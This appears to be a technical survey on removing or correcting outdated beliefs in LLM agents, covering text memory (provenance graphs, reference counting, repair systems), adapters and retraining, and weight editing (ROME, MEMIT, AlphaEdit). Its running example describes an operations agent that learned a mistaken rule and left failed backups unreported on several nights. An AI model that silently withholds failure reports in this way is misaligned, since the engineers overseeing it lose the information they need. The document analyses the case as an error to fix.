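Newer tests look for what a string search would miss. One condition in *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) stores a fact as three separate labelled parts, so the whole string appears nowhere. *MemCut* (2026) compares several kinds of derived information. After cleanup, facts that require following a chain of relations were the easiest to recover in 12 of 16 configurations. The entries supporting these facts named the right people and firms but shared little wording with the deletion request, which is also why the backup rule is hard to find.

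### Following a message to what came from it

A more reliable way to find the rule is to record, when the agent writes something, what it had just read. Ohrimenko bases her definition of deletion on such a record. Let $\text{context}(m')$ be the messages that the model read before it wrote $m'$. The dependence set of a message $m$ contains $m$ itself, every message written with $m$ in its context, every message written with one of those in its context, and so on:

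$$\text{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \;\cup \bigcup_{m' :\; m \,\in\, \text{context}(m')} \text{Dep}(m')$$

Deleting $m$ means removing all of $\text{Dep}(m)$ from the history and keeping everything else.

Her example is an eight-message conversation in which the user writes the odd-numbered messages and the model writes the even-numbered ones. In message 1 the user says she lives in Paris, and in message 2 the model acknowledges it. Messages 4 and 8 don't state where she lives, but a reader could work it out from them. Suppose the model read the messages listed below before each reply.

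| Reply | Messages the model read | Deleted along with message 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | No |
| 8 | 1 and 7 | Yes |

The dependence set of message 1 is therefore messages 1, 2, 4 and 8. The user's questions and reply 6 stay. If the model had read the whole conversation before each reply, reply 6 would also have to be deleted, even if it had nothing to do with Paris.

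Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, keeps this record as a provenance graph, with an arrow from each message to every reply that drew on it. It starts a fresh model session for each question and supplies at most five stored messages, chosen by similarity. When the user asks it to delete something, DeLLM finds the matching messages, follows the arrows and removes whatever it reaches.

She compared DeLLM with a model that reread the whole history and was told to honour deletion requests, and with a model that had no memory. One set of facts described 100 invented people. The other came from TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, and the user asked the system to delete 40 facts about two of those authors. The table shows how often each system correctly answered questions about the deleted facts.

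| Model and facts | Full memory, before and after deletion | DeLLM, before and after deletion | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano, people | 100%, 96% | 100%, 2.5% | 1% |
| gpt-4.1-nano, authors | 75%, 70% | 95%, 27.5% | 32.5% |
| gpt-5-nano, people | 100%, 98.5% | 100%, 2.5% | 1.7% |
| gpt-5-nano, authors | 89%, 95% | 92.5%, 37.5% | 35% |

After deletion, DeLLM did at most 2.5 percentage points better than a model that had never seen the facts. Ohrimenko gives the largest gap as 1.5%, but her results for gpt-5-nano on the author questions show 2.5. A model without memory gets about a third of the author questions right by guessing. With full memory, gpt-5-nano improved after the deletion requests, possibly because each request repeated the fact the model was supposed to forget.

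DeLLM also answered questions about the remaining facts at least as well as before. It was mainly worse at recalling older conversations between real people. With gpt-4.1-nano, it answered 79% of those questions correctly, compared with 84% for full memory, because five messages don't always include the one with the answer.

These results depend on favourable conditions. The user specified which message to remove, so DeLLM didn't have to work out what she meant. The tests also measured only the system's outputs, not its actions.

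### How one deletion can spread

Most assistants include the previous exchange as context when they write a reply. Ohrimenko points out that each reply then depends on the one before it, so deleting an early message means deleting every later reply too. If a user deletes the message that prompted the tenth of 200 replies, 191 replies must be deleted. This is why DeLLM doesn't automatically include the latest messages.

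The operations agent is in the same position as those assistants. Since that Monday, it has started every session by loading the notes file with the line about the suspended check. So under the strict definition, everything it has written since then depends on the engineer's message, including its entry about the on-call handover and its notes on repairs unrelated to backups.

What people wrote would survive, because the arrows lead only to the model's own text. The DeLLM tests therefore probably understate the loss, since their questions were about facts the user had stated, and those statements stay in the store however many replies are deleted. An operations agent loses more because much of its stored information is text it wrote while working.

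Ohrimenko suggests relaxing the rule by removing only the messages written directly from the deleted one, stopping after a fixed number of steps, or estimating which messages actually influenced a reply. The first option is risky here because, if the agent inferred its reporting rule from the notes line and not from the engineer's message, the reporting rule is two steps from that message and would not be removed.

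### Rebuilding an entry or keeping it

A system can rewrite a summary from its remaining sources instead of deleting it. Ohrimenko proposes this for conversation summaries, using the graph to find those sources. This works only if the program has kept them. The new summary may also differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the deletion, because a language model rarely summarises the same material identically twice.

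A third approach keeps a derived entry if something else supports it. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with reference counting, which tracks how many sources support each derived entry. When the user deletes a source, the system lowers the count for each entry that drew on it and removes entries whose count reaches zero. It also marks higher-level conclusions as outdated and adds the deleted source to a blocklist so that searches skip it.

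They tested the system on three sets of medical questions. Before the deletion, an agent using its memory correctly answered 78%, 84% and 68% of the questions it was supposed to forget. Afterwards it answered 14%, 30% and 26% correctly. Accuracy on the questions it should have kept changed by at most two points. The remaining correct answers needn't come from leftover memories, because a medical model may know or guess the answer to an exam question. A survey, *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), notes that the test didn't use any one person's history over time, where shared summaries would build up.

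Wang and colleagues also treat shared entries inconsistently. Their formal definition removes every descendant of the deleted item, but their description of the procedure keeps descendants that have other sources. They seem to intend the second version, since they argue that deleting every descendant would destroy shared entries.

A count of sources doesn't show which source supports which statement. If the weekly summary drew on 30 messages and the engineer deletes one, the summary still has 29 sources, but none of them supports the clause about the suspended check. A truth maintenance system avoids this problem by storing the reasons for each belief separately. Storing one fact per entry would also help.

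Support counts can also be wrong. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports two such faults in a memory system that merges similar lessons. An early version of the merging step dropped the counts without warning, and another fault counted a source twice whenever the language model listed it twice. The developers now check that each merge leaves the total support unchanged. Even a correct total can mislead, because one agent's repetition of a claim may look like new evidence for it, as *When Agents Need to Consolidate Memories* (2026) warns.

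### Repairing a chain of entries

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step system that combines removal with rebuilding. The system starts from the invalid entry and follows a provenance graph to everything derived from it.

1. It withdraws every affected entry, so the agent can't use any of them during the repair.
2. It works out which ones it could rebuild from valid sources.
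3. It chooses which of those are worth rebuilding.
4. It rebuilds and checks them, and returns only those that pass.

The order matters for the backup rule. If the system rebuilt entries before withdrawing the old ones, a backup could fail in the meantime and the agent would not report it.

The third step is an optimisation problem. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the system rebuilds entry $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, let $w_i$ be the value of having the entry back, and let $c_i$ be the cost of rebuilding it. The number $\lambda$ sets how much cost counts against value. Among the entries that can be rebuilt, the system solves

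$$\max_x \sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\,x_i \quad \text{subject to } x_i \le x_j \text{ whenever } i \text{ needs } j$$

The condition prevents the system from rebuilding an entry without the entries it relies on. Suppose a monthly report draws on the weekly summary, and $\lambda$ is 0.3, the value in the main experiments. If the summary has a value of 1 and a cost of 5, rebuilding it alone scores 1 − 0.3 × 5, or −0.5. If the report has a value of 3 and a cost of 2, it scores 2.4. Together they score 1.9, so the system rebuilds both, though the summary isn't worth rebuilding by itself. A standard algorithm called min-cut finds the best choice exactly.

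Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on records from ToolBench, in which agents call software tools, and MemoryArena, in which tasks span several sessions. After a deletion, a correction or a change to a tool, six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries available to the agent, while MemoRepair left none. Its design guarantees this result if the graph is complete, and deleting every descendant would achieve the same. The more informative result is the share of repairable descendants that MemoRepair rebuilt and returned, which the table shows.

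| Event | ToolBench | MemoryArena |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Correction | 45.1% | 33.1% |
| Changed tool | 36.5% | 17.0% |

Better selection of repairs would not have helped much, because attempting every possible one after a deletion would have returned only 24.6% and 5.5%, with considerably more work. The usual obstacle in MemoryArena was that an entry couldn't be recomputed without the deleted source. A correction supplies a replacement value, which is a practical reason to tell an agent that the check has resumed rather than only delete the news that it was suspended.

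When Zhao and colleagues checked only the format of rebuilt entries, 88.6% of the stale ones passed, compared with 29.8% when they checked only performance on tasks. None passed both checks. A rewritten weekly summary could be well organised and still mention the suspension, so somebody has to check its content.

All of this depends on a complete graph. When the researchers randomly dropped 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed available, and when they dropped 5%, 61.8% did. One missing link hides everything beyond it. If an entry lies at the end of a single chain of $n$ links and each link is missing with probability $p$, the system fails to reach it with probability

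$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1% and 19 links, this gives about 17%, close to the measured figure. The chain from the engineer's message through the notes line to the rule has only two links, so random losses would hide the rule about 2% of the time. The greater danger is that the agent never recorded how it arrived at the rule.

In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same limit for a system that handles each type of descendant differently. When somebody retracts a belief, MemTX also revokes the beliefs derived from it and sets summaries aside for rebuilding. If the agent acted on the belief, MemTX records a duty to reverse the action or logs the action as irreversible. This comes closer to the repair a correction needs. But the operations agent's mistake was to send no report, and an action log has no entry for a call the agent never made, so the engineer would still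 have to look for the failed backups herself.

### The weekly summary and the reporting rule

None of the three remedies is best for both items.

| Remedy | Weekly summary | Reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every descendant | The team loses the whole week's summary | The rule goes |
| Rebuild from remaining sources | The summary returns without the clause | The rule goes, unless the model infers it again from old logs |
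| Keep entries with other support | The summary stays, with the clause | The rule goes only if the message was its sole recorded source |

Rebuilding works best for the summary. If the engineer is correcting the belief, she can note in the new version that the check was suspended until Thursday, which also preserves the dated record. If she has to erase the message, she should leave the suspension out of the new version.

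The rule should be deleted, since it was never a sound inference. Reference counting is the riskiest remedy here. The agent's logs include several nights when a backup failed and the agent said nothing. If the system lists those nights as evidence for the rule, the rule's count stays above zero and the system keeps it, even though the agent said nothing only because of the rule.

All three also assume that the agent recorded where the rule came from. If it didn't, the engineer should read the list of working rules herself, which is feasible because the list is short enough to load in every session.

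### How the belief comes back

Even after a complete cleanup, the deleted fact can return if the original message is still in a log, because a scheduled job such as OpenClaw's dreaming process may read it again. A similar job in *MindMemOS* starts from selected records, gathers others about the same person or thing, and has a language model merge or archive them. A job that read the engineer's old message without her later correction could write the suspension into a new summary.

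Wang and colleagues call this kind of return "backflow". In their account, the agent retrieves a leftover trace of the deleted item, uses it in a reply and saves the result as a new memory. Their blocklist stops searches from returning the deleted entries. In a test where the agent stored, used and then deleted medical facts, the retrieval rate for those facts fell from 100% to zero. But the list blocks entries by identifier, so it wouldn't block a new summary, which gets a new identifier. The test also had no scheduled job that read old logs after the deletion, so it doesn't show how often a belief returns that way.

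A deleted fact can also survive in less visible copies. According to *Forget the Lineage*, version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. Restoring a backup could also bring back the message, the summary and the rule.

The engineer should therefore deal with the logs before rebuilding the summaries, as in the re-summarising mode that Chen and colleagues tested. To correct the fact, she can leave her message in the log and add a note beside it saying when the suspension ended, so that any job that reads one also reads the other. To erase it, she has to remove the message from the logs too.

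The rule can return even if no log mentions the suspension, because agents tend to copy what they did before. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that stored past tasks with their results and retrieved similar ones as examples. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, whether or not the stored output was right.

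Saving everything therefore spread mistakes. An agent that queried medical records was right 16.9% of the time with a fixed set of examples and 13.0% when it also saved all its own work. A driving agent's success rate fell from 40.5% to 32.5%, while the performance of an agent that classified network attacks hardly changed. When the researchers let the agents save only correct results, all three did better than with the fixed set, and the medical agent reached 38.9%. When they gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples with the answers corrected, its performance improved at once, which suggests that errors in the examples had lowered it.

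Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting any record whose use had led to poor results on average. This method needs no provenance graph, so it might remove a harmful example whose origin nobody recorded. It raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when each result was judged accurately, but accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model was the judge.

In the backup example, a night when the agent saw a failure and reported nothing looks uneventful in the logs, so a language model could easily count it as a success. The engineer should mark those nights as mistakes before the agent retrieves them as examples of what to do when a backup fails.

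## Learned memory that can be taken out or retrained

The agent's adapter may also have been trained on the logs of those nights. The engineer can't read the adapter's weights to find the mistaken belief and mark it as wrong, so she has to remove or rebuild whole blocks of them. How much else she loses depends on whether a known set of weights holds that belief and little besides.

### Which beliefs have an address

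Most adapters in use are of a type called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, write the adapted weights as

$$W = \overline{W} + X^\top Y$$

Here $\overline{W}$ is one of the model's original matrices, with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. Training changes only $X$ and $Y$, which have $r$ rows each, where $r is small. With $d$ at 4,096 and $r$ at 16, the adapter adds about 131,000 numbers to a matrix of nearly 17 million. Setting $X$ or $Y$ to zero gives back exactly $\overline{W}$, so removing the adapter restores the original model.

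*Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) trains one such adapter per document. When a query comes in, the program searches for relevant documents as usual, but loads their adapters instead of pasting their text into the context window. The engineer can therefore remove a whole document by detaching its adapter, but can't remove a single sentence that way. If a week's log counts as one document, detaching its adapter to remove an outdated fact also removes the fact that the on-call handover moved to Thursday. To keep the rest of the log, the engineer would have to train a replacement adapter on the log without the outdated fact. Training one adapter per week or month has the same limitation.

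Memory layers divide what the model learns more finely. Each one replaces an ordinary layer with a large table of slots. Each slot is a trainable key and value, and every token reads the few slots whose keys match it best. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), training on new text changes only the slots that this text reads unusually often compared with a background collection. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) builds such layers into an existing small model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, and uses a different statistic to pick which slots to change.

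Memory slots don't correspond one-to-one with beliefs. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) uses 16,384 slots in each of three layers, and for each token the model reads the 16 best-matching slots in each layer. A single word therefore draws on at least 48 slots, which other facts may share. "Forgetting" in the title means the accidental loss of old skills, so low forgetting doesn't show that a method makes deliberate deletion easier.

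Edit codebooks come closer to storing each belief in its own place. GRACE, a method for correcting a model many times, attaches a codebook, or list of key-value pairs, to one layer. When the model's internal representation of a query is close enough to a key, the paired value replaces the layer's output. WISE instead trains corrections into a separate copy of some of the model's weights. It uses partly overlapping portions of that copy and later merges them, so a correction has no entry of its own.

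Two other designs don't store each fact at its own address. Larimar writes every fact across a single matrix, which the model uses when it answers. Titans, an architecture from Google researchers, updates the weights of a small memory network while the model reads, and each update starts from the weights left by the last. Fine-tuning the whole model likewise spreads the contents of the logs over all its weights.

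The table gives the exact way to remove one belief from each design. Its last column is based only on published work, and a company could be using any of these designs privately.

| Learned memory | Exact route | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter per document | Detach it, or rebuild it from the cleaned document | LoRA is in wide use; this scheme is research |
| Adapter per period | Rebuild it, and any later ones that built on it | LoRA is in wide use; this scheme is mostly research |
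| Memory-layer slots | Restore the slots' saved values, if no later training changed them | Research |
| Edit codebook (GRACE) | Delete the pair | Research |
| Memory matrix (Larimar) | Subtract the fact | Research |
| Weights updated while running (Titans) | Restore the weights saved before the fact and rerun what followed | Research |
| Fine-tuning of the whole model | Return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain without the item | In wide use |

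*Larimar* (Das, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2024) lists GRACE as having no deletion function. Removing a pair from GRACE's codebook by hand would presumably stop the edit, but the model would then go back to the answer it gave before the edit.

### Subtracting a fact from a shared memory

Larimar shows that a fact can be removable without having an address. An encoder turns each fact into a list of numbers $x_i$, and the program calculates weights $w_i$ that determine how to spread the list over the rows of the memory matrix $M$. A second matrix, $C$, keeps a running total of the weights used so far. The update is

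$$C_i = C_{i-1} + \alpha\, w_i^\top w_i, \qquad M_i = M_{i-1} + \alpha\, C_i^{-1} w_i^\top (x_i - w_i M_{i-1})$$

with $\alpha = 1$ to write a fact and $\alpha = -1$ to forget it. After each step, $M$ is the best fit, in the least-squares sense, to all the facts written and not forgotten.

Suppose the memory were a single number and every fact had a weight of 1. After the program writes 4 and then 10, the memory holds their average, 7. Forgetting 10 reduces $C$ from 2 to 1 and gives 7 − (10 − 7), or 4, the value before the program wrote 10. But the program has to subtract exactly what it wrote. If it encodes a paraphrase and subtracts 9 instead, the result is 7 − (9 − 7), or 5, and some of the deleted fact remains.

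Few experiments seem to have removed a single fact from a learned memory, and those below are small. Das and colleagues wrote 512 facts into a matrix with 512 rows, deleted one, and measured recall. In the larger of their two models, recall of the deleted fact was 0% on one dataset and 3% on another, while recall of the remaining facts was 99.3% and 86%. With 1,024 facts, recall of the remaining facts fell to 71% and 50%. Much of that loss probably comes from overcrowding, since accuracy on the first dataset had already dropped to 82% when the memory held that many facts.

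However, the test doesn't measure the effect of deletion alone. After deleting a fact, the program stored the same question again with the answer "unknown", so the low recall may be partly due to the new entry.

*Kathleen Remembers* (2026) describes a cleaner test. Its model adds key-value pairs together in one long vector. To delete a fact, the program recomputes that fact's contribution from the original passage and subtracts it. With five facts in each text, recall of the erased fact fell from 82.5% to 4.3%, where guessing would give 3.8%. Recall of the other four was 84.1%. Reading the vector directly also did no better than chance, so the deletion hadn't merely suppressed the fact in the model's output. Results were similar for texts four times as long.

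A third approach trains the model from the start to keep facts outside its weights. The model in *Co-LMLM* (2026) looks facts up in a learned external memory, and the operator deletes a fact by removing its entries. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, the model's general performance held up after deletion. A statistical test found no significant difference on the deleted facts between this model and one that never had them, though that doesn't prove there is no difference.

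All three experiments concern what a model answers. None of these results shows whether an agent would stop keeping quiet about failed backups.

### Retraining only what the item touched

When no smaller part of the model can be removed, the exact method is to retrain it without the item. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to reduce the computation this takes, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). SISA splits the training data into shards, puts each item in only one of them, and trains a separate model on each shard. The models then vote on every answer. Within a shard, training adds the data slice by slice and saves the weights before each new slice. To delete an item, the operator retrains only that shard's model, starting from the weights saved just before the item's slice was added.

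With $S$ shards and $R$ slices, removing one item is at best

$$\frac{(R+1)\,S}{2}$$

times as fast as retraining everything. For 20 shards of 50 slices, that is 510 times. The gain shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. Bourtoule and colleagues report a speed-up of 4.63 times for eight requests on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers. Eight requests spread at random would touch about seven of the 20 shards.

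Each model is also trained on less data. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, SISA made retraining only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19 percentage points. Starting from a pretrained model reduced the accuracy drop on such difficult tasks to about two points. This smaller drop is the better guide for an agent's adapter, because an adapter is always added to a pretrained model.

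An operator with a single model can remove examples by returning to a checkpoint and replaying the training without them. In *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025), the training program logged the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. The replay reused these but replaced each deleted example with a dummy given zero weight. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the result was bit-for-bit identical to that of a separate run that ignored the same 5% of the data.

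The replay took 3,136 seconds, against 3,183 for the original training, because one of the deleted examples came almost at the beginning. If $m$ affected examples lie at random positions in a single pass through the data, the expected share of the run to repeat is roughly

$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

That is half the run for one example and 95% of it for 20 examples. The method also depends on logs and checkpoints from the original run. Without them, the operator can still retrain from the base model, but can't reproduce the same run with only the item missing.

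### Ten weekly adapters

Suppose the operations agent gets a new adapter each week for ten weeks, and the engineer's message about the suspended check arrives in week 3. For the moment, assume that no other week's logs contain the belief. If every adapter starts from the original model and trains on its own week alone, she rebuilds one. If each continues from the adapter before it, all those from week 3 on depend on the message, and she rebuilds eight. With $n$ chained adapters and an error in week $k$, the number is

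$$n - k + 1$$

She could also add ten independent adapters together into one set of weights. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, show that this can keep deletion cheap. If $M_0$ is the original model and $\Delta_i$ is the change that training on week $i$ makes to it, the merged model is

$$M = M_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{10} \Delta_i$$

The program stores only $M$. To remove week 3, it reproduces $\Delta_3$ by repeating that week's training exactly, then subtracts it from $M$. This requires the original logs, including the unwanted message, and the same hardware and software. Subtracting $\Delta_3$ also removes everything else the agent learned that week, so she has to train again on the cleaned logs and add the resulting update to $M$.

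The table counts how many weeks' worth of logs she has to train on.

| Training scheme | Belief in week 3 only | Belief in weeks 3 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent adapters | 1 | 2 |
| Each adapter built on the last | 8 | 8 |
| Independent adapters merged into one | 2 | 4 |
| One adapter trained on all ten weeks together | 10 | 10 |

Merging reduces accuracy. When Kuo and colleagues merged models trained on 200 invented authors, the merged model answered questions about those authors no better than the untrained model. Their method, SIFT-Masks, restored most of the lost performance by storing a mask for each task that selects which merged weights to use. Each mask depends only on that task's data and a random pattern fixed before training, which limits the computation needed for deletion. Removing one of 500 tasks required retraining on only that task, whereas a model trained on all the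 tasks together had to be retrained on the other 499. But the program had to know which task a question belonged to, and a question an agent receives about backups isn't labelled with the week in which it learned the answer.

S³T, built by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, is the closest published match to chained weekly adapters. It trains different LoRA layers in sequence, each on one more slice of data than the last. To delete an item from slice $i$, it switches off the layers from $i$ onwards and keeps running without retraining. The operations agent would keep only weeks 1 and 2. Rebuilding the rest would take more training than the table suggests, because each layer retrains on all the earlier slices as well as its own. The eight rebuilds would cover 3 + 4 + … + 10 = 52 weeks' worth of logs, compared with 55 for the whole series.

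To lose less, S³T trains several copies with the slices in different orders and switches to whichever copy loses the least. A copy that learned weeks 4 to 10 first, then 1 to 3, would lose only week 3. In a test with image data, S³T handled 1,000 deletion requests 2.8 times faster than SISA and 25 times faster than retraining after each one. The order of the images didn't matter in that test, but order does matter for an agent's memory, because a copy that learns week 2 after week 10 may return the older value of a fact that has changed.

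### Where isolation fails

Even with independent adapters, rebuilding one is probably not enough for the backup example. The notes file loads at the start of every session, so the logs from week 4 on also contain "Nightly backup check: suspended," and each later adapter has learned from them. If nobody corrects the notes before week 10 ends, the engineer has to rebuild eight adapters. SISA reduces retraining by assuming that each item belongs to one shard, but an agent that keeps rereading its notes repeats the same item across many shards.

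Even with the sentence removed, the logs would still include nights when a backup failed and the agent reported nothing. She has to leave out those nights too, or add the report the agent should have made, so that the new adapters don't learn to leave failures unreported.

Paraphrases are a further problem because Abdullah X's replay removes only the examples listed in the request. A reworded copy under another identifier goes back into training. Document adapters are deliberately trained on such copies. *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters* (2025) describes having a language model rewrite each document several times and generate questions and answers from it before training. Rebuilding an adapter to remove a belief therefore requires generating this material again from the cleaned document.

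A belief can also get into a part that several modules share. *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* normally starts each adapter from random numbers, but also describes starting them all from the same pretrained adapter. *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) trains document adapters on top of a shared task adapter. *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a single trained network to generate adapters from documents. If the engineer's message was in the data used to train any of these shared parts, detaching one document's adapter doesn't remove the message's influence.

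Designers can avoid this by training the shared part on other data. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) describes an image classifier that forgets an example when the operator deletes its entry. In one version, the shared encoder never saw any example that might later have to be deleted. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training a controller to weight each model's vote, but judged that the modest gain in accuracy didn't justify retraining the controller whenever somebody deleted part of its training data. Kuo and colleagues reject grouping tasks by similarity for much the same reason, since removing one task could change the groups.

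The base model may also have learned the fact, and deleting a memory entry can't remove it from there. Das and colleagues took about 300 facts that their model had already learned and wrote "unknown" into Larimar's memory as the answer to each. When they asked each question in four new wordings, with five attempts per wording, the model still gave the old answer for 17.6% of the facts.

An error removed from either the text memory or the weights can also return from the other. Wang and colleagues found in a study of medical agents that cleaning the weights but not the memory store made it easier for an attacker to tell which records the agent had once held. The engineer should therefore correct the notes, summaries and rules before she rebuilds any adapter. Otherwise the following week's training will train the new adapter on the old error.

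## Editing and unlearning weights that cannot be separated

The engineer can rebuild an adapter only while it is still a separate set of weights. If the company has merged its weekly adapters into the model, or fine-tuned the whole model on the logs, and kept no checkpoint from before her message, the engineer has to change the weights in place, by model editing or unlearning.

### The rank-one update

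Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block with two main weight matrices. ROME (rank-one model editing), introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), treats the second matrix as a memory. The matrix takes in a key, a list of numbers that identifies a subject such as the nightly backup check, and outputs a value, which carries what the model has learned about that subject. According to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), ROME's developers had traced the recall of facts to the feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers.

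To make an edit, the program runs the model on text that mentions the subject and records the key $k$ at the subject's last token. It does this after several different opening phrases and averages the results, so that the key depends less on context. It then searches for a value $v$ that makes the model give the new answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same steps to a different type of network. Finally, the program changes the matrix so that $k$ produces $v$:

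$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

$W$ is the matrix before the edit and $W'$ is the matrix after it. $Wk$ is the old value, so $v - Wk$ is the change the edit has to make. $C$ is the sum of $k_i k_i^\top$ over the keys $k_i$ the model produces on a large sample of ordinary text, and $C^{-1}$ is its inverse. The symbol $\top$ means that a column of numbers is written as a row. The added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row, which is what "rank one" means. Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$.

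Every other key passes through the same changed matrix. For another key $k'$, the value changes by

$$W'k' - Wk' = (v - Wk)\;\frac{k^\top C^{-1} k'}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

The fraction is the share of the change that the other memory receives. Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every key as it is, and the two keys are $k = (1, 0)$ and $k' = (0.8, 0.6)$. The share is then 0.8. If $W$ is the single row (2, 5), the two values start at 2 and 4.6. An edit meant to change only the first value, raising it to 12, turns $W$ into (12, 5) and also raises the second value by 8, to 12.6. Both keys have length 1, so the share equals their cosine similarity, which a vector store uses to rank entries.

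In a real model, $C$ reduces the share for keys that are common in ordinary text. In this example, adding nine occurrences of (0.8, 0.6) to the identity matrix would reduce the share from 80% to about 19%. But a general sample of text will contain few keys about one company's servers, so $C$ probably gives those memories little protection.

### Limiting the change to other facts

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduces MEMIT, which edits many facts at once and spreads each edit over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME forces the matrix to produce the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT finds the best overall fit to the new and old facts. For a single fact in a single layer, this changes the divisor in ROME's formula to $1 + k^\top C^{-1}k$. In the example, the edited value moves from 2 to 7, and the other value moves from 4.6 to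 8.6. Both changes are half as large as with ROME, but the other value still changes by 80% as much as the edited one.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) instead protects a chosen set of keys. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, give its formula for $\Delta$, the matrix that the program adds to $W$:

$$\Delta = R K^\top P\,\big(K_p K_p^\top P + K K^\top P + I\big)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K$ are the keys of the facts to edit, and the columns of $R$ are the required changes to their values. $K_p$ contains the keys from earlier edits, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $P$ is a projection that removes every direction used by the protected keys, so the update does not change their values.

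Protecting the key (0.8, 0.6) in the example keeps its value at 4.6, but leaves only one direction for the edit, and that direction is poorly aligned with $k$. To reach 12 exactly, the program would have to add (10, −13.3) to $W$. The value of an unprotected key at (0.6, −0.8) would then change by 16.7, which is more than the change to the edited fact, whereas the original update would have changed it by 6. A real model has thousands of directions to choose from, so the effect should be much milder, but protecting one set of memories can still increase the damage to others.

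Park and colleagues' method, SUIT, removes the parts of a key that many subjects share, such as whatever marks a word as a proper noun. It also restricts the change in value to two directions, one that favours the new answer and one that favours the old. In tests on neighbouring facts, the shared parts of the keys accounted for 81% of AlphaEdit's change, measured by its squared size, but only 2% of SUIT's.

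The table shows the results after 1,000 edits to LLaMA3 8B in batches of 100. General ability is the average score on six standard language tests, and the unedited model scored 63.4.

| Method | Edits that worked | Neighbouring facts kept | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 76.2% | 28.2% | 60.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 31.0% | 62.2 |
| SUIT | 99.7% | 74.2% | 63.0 |

After editing with AlphaEdit, the model lost more than two thirds of the neighbouring facts, but its general ability hardly changed, so an engineer who ran only standard tests would miss the damage. Part of the measured loss is due to strict scoring, which required the model to reproduce the old answer exactly. When Park and colleagues checked only whether the old answer was still more probable than the new one, 72.7% of the neighbouring facts survived.

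A single edit does much less harm than 1,000, but a fact like the state of a backup check changes often, and each change needs another edit. When the 1,000 edits were made one at a time, MEMIT's scores fell to zero, AlphaEdit kept 16.5% of the neighbouring facts, and SUIT kept 71.9%. After 5,000 edits in batches, SUIT kept only 19.5%. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already found that repeated edits with ROME and MEMIT damaged other facts and made the model forget earlier edits.

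### Consequences of an edited fact

An edit can also leave too much unchanged. As Hase and colleagues argue, it is often unclear what a rational edit should change, but some consequences are beyond dispute. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark of such cases that draws facts from Wikidata and applies six tests to each edit. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

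The table describes the six tests and gives the share of correct answers that Park and colleagues later measured for 100 edits to well-known subjects.

| Test | In the Prince example | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings now include Prince | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Two steps, starting from the edited subject | The profession of Prince's sibling | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
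| Two steps, arriving at the edited subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Other names for the subject | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Other correct answers kept | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 0.074 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Other facts about the subject kept | Prince's mother is the same | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

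Logical generalisation is the closest of these to the step from "the check is running" to "report failed backups", and AlphaEdit succeeded at it about a fifth of the time. The two-step question with a score of zero is like asking about "the job that reads last night's copy", where the model has to identify the nightly check before it can recall the check's status.

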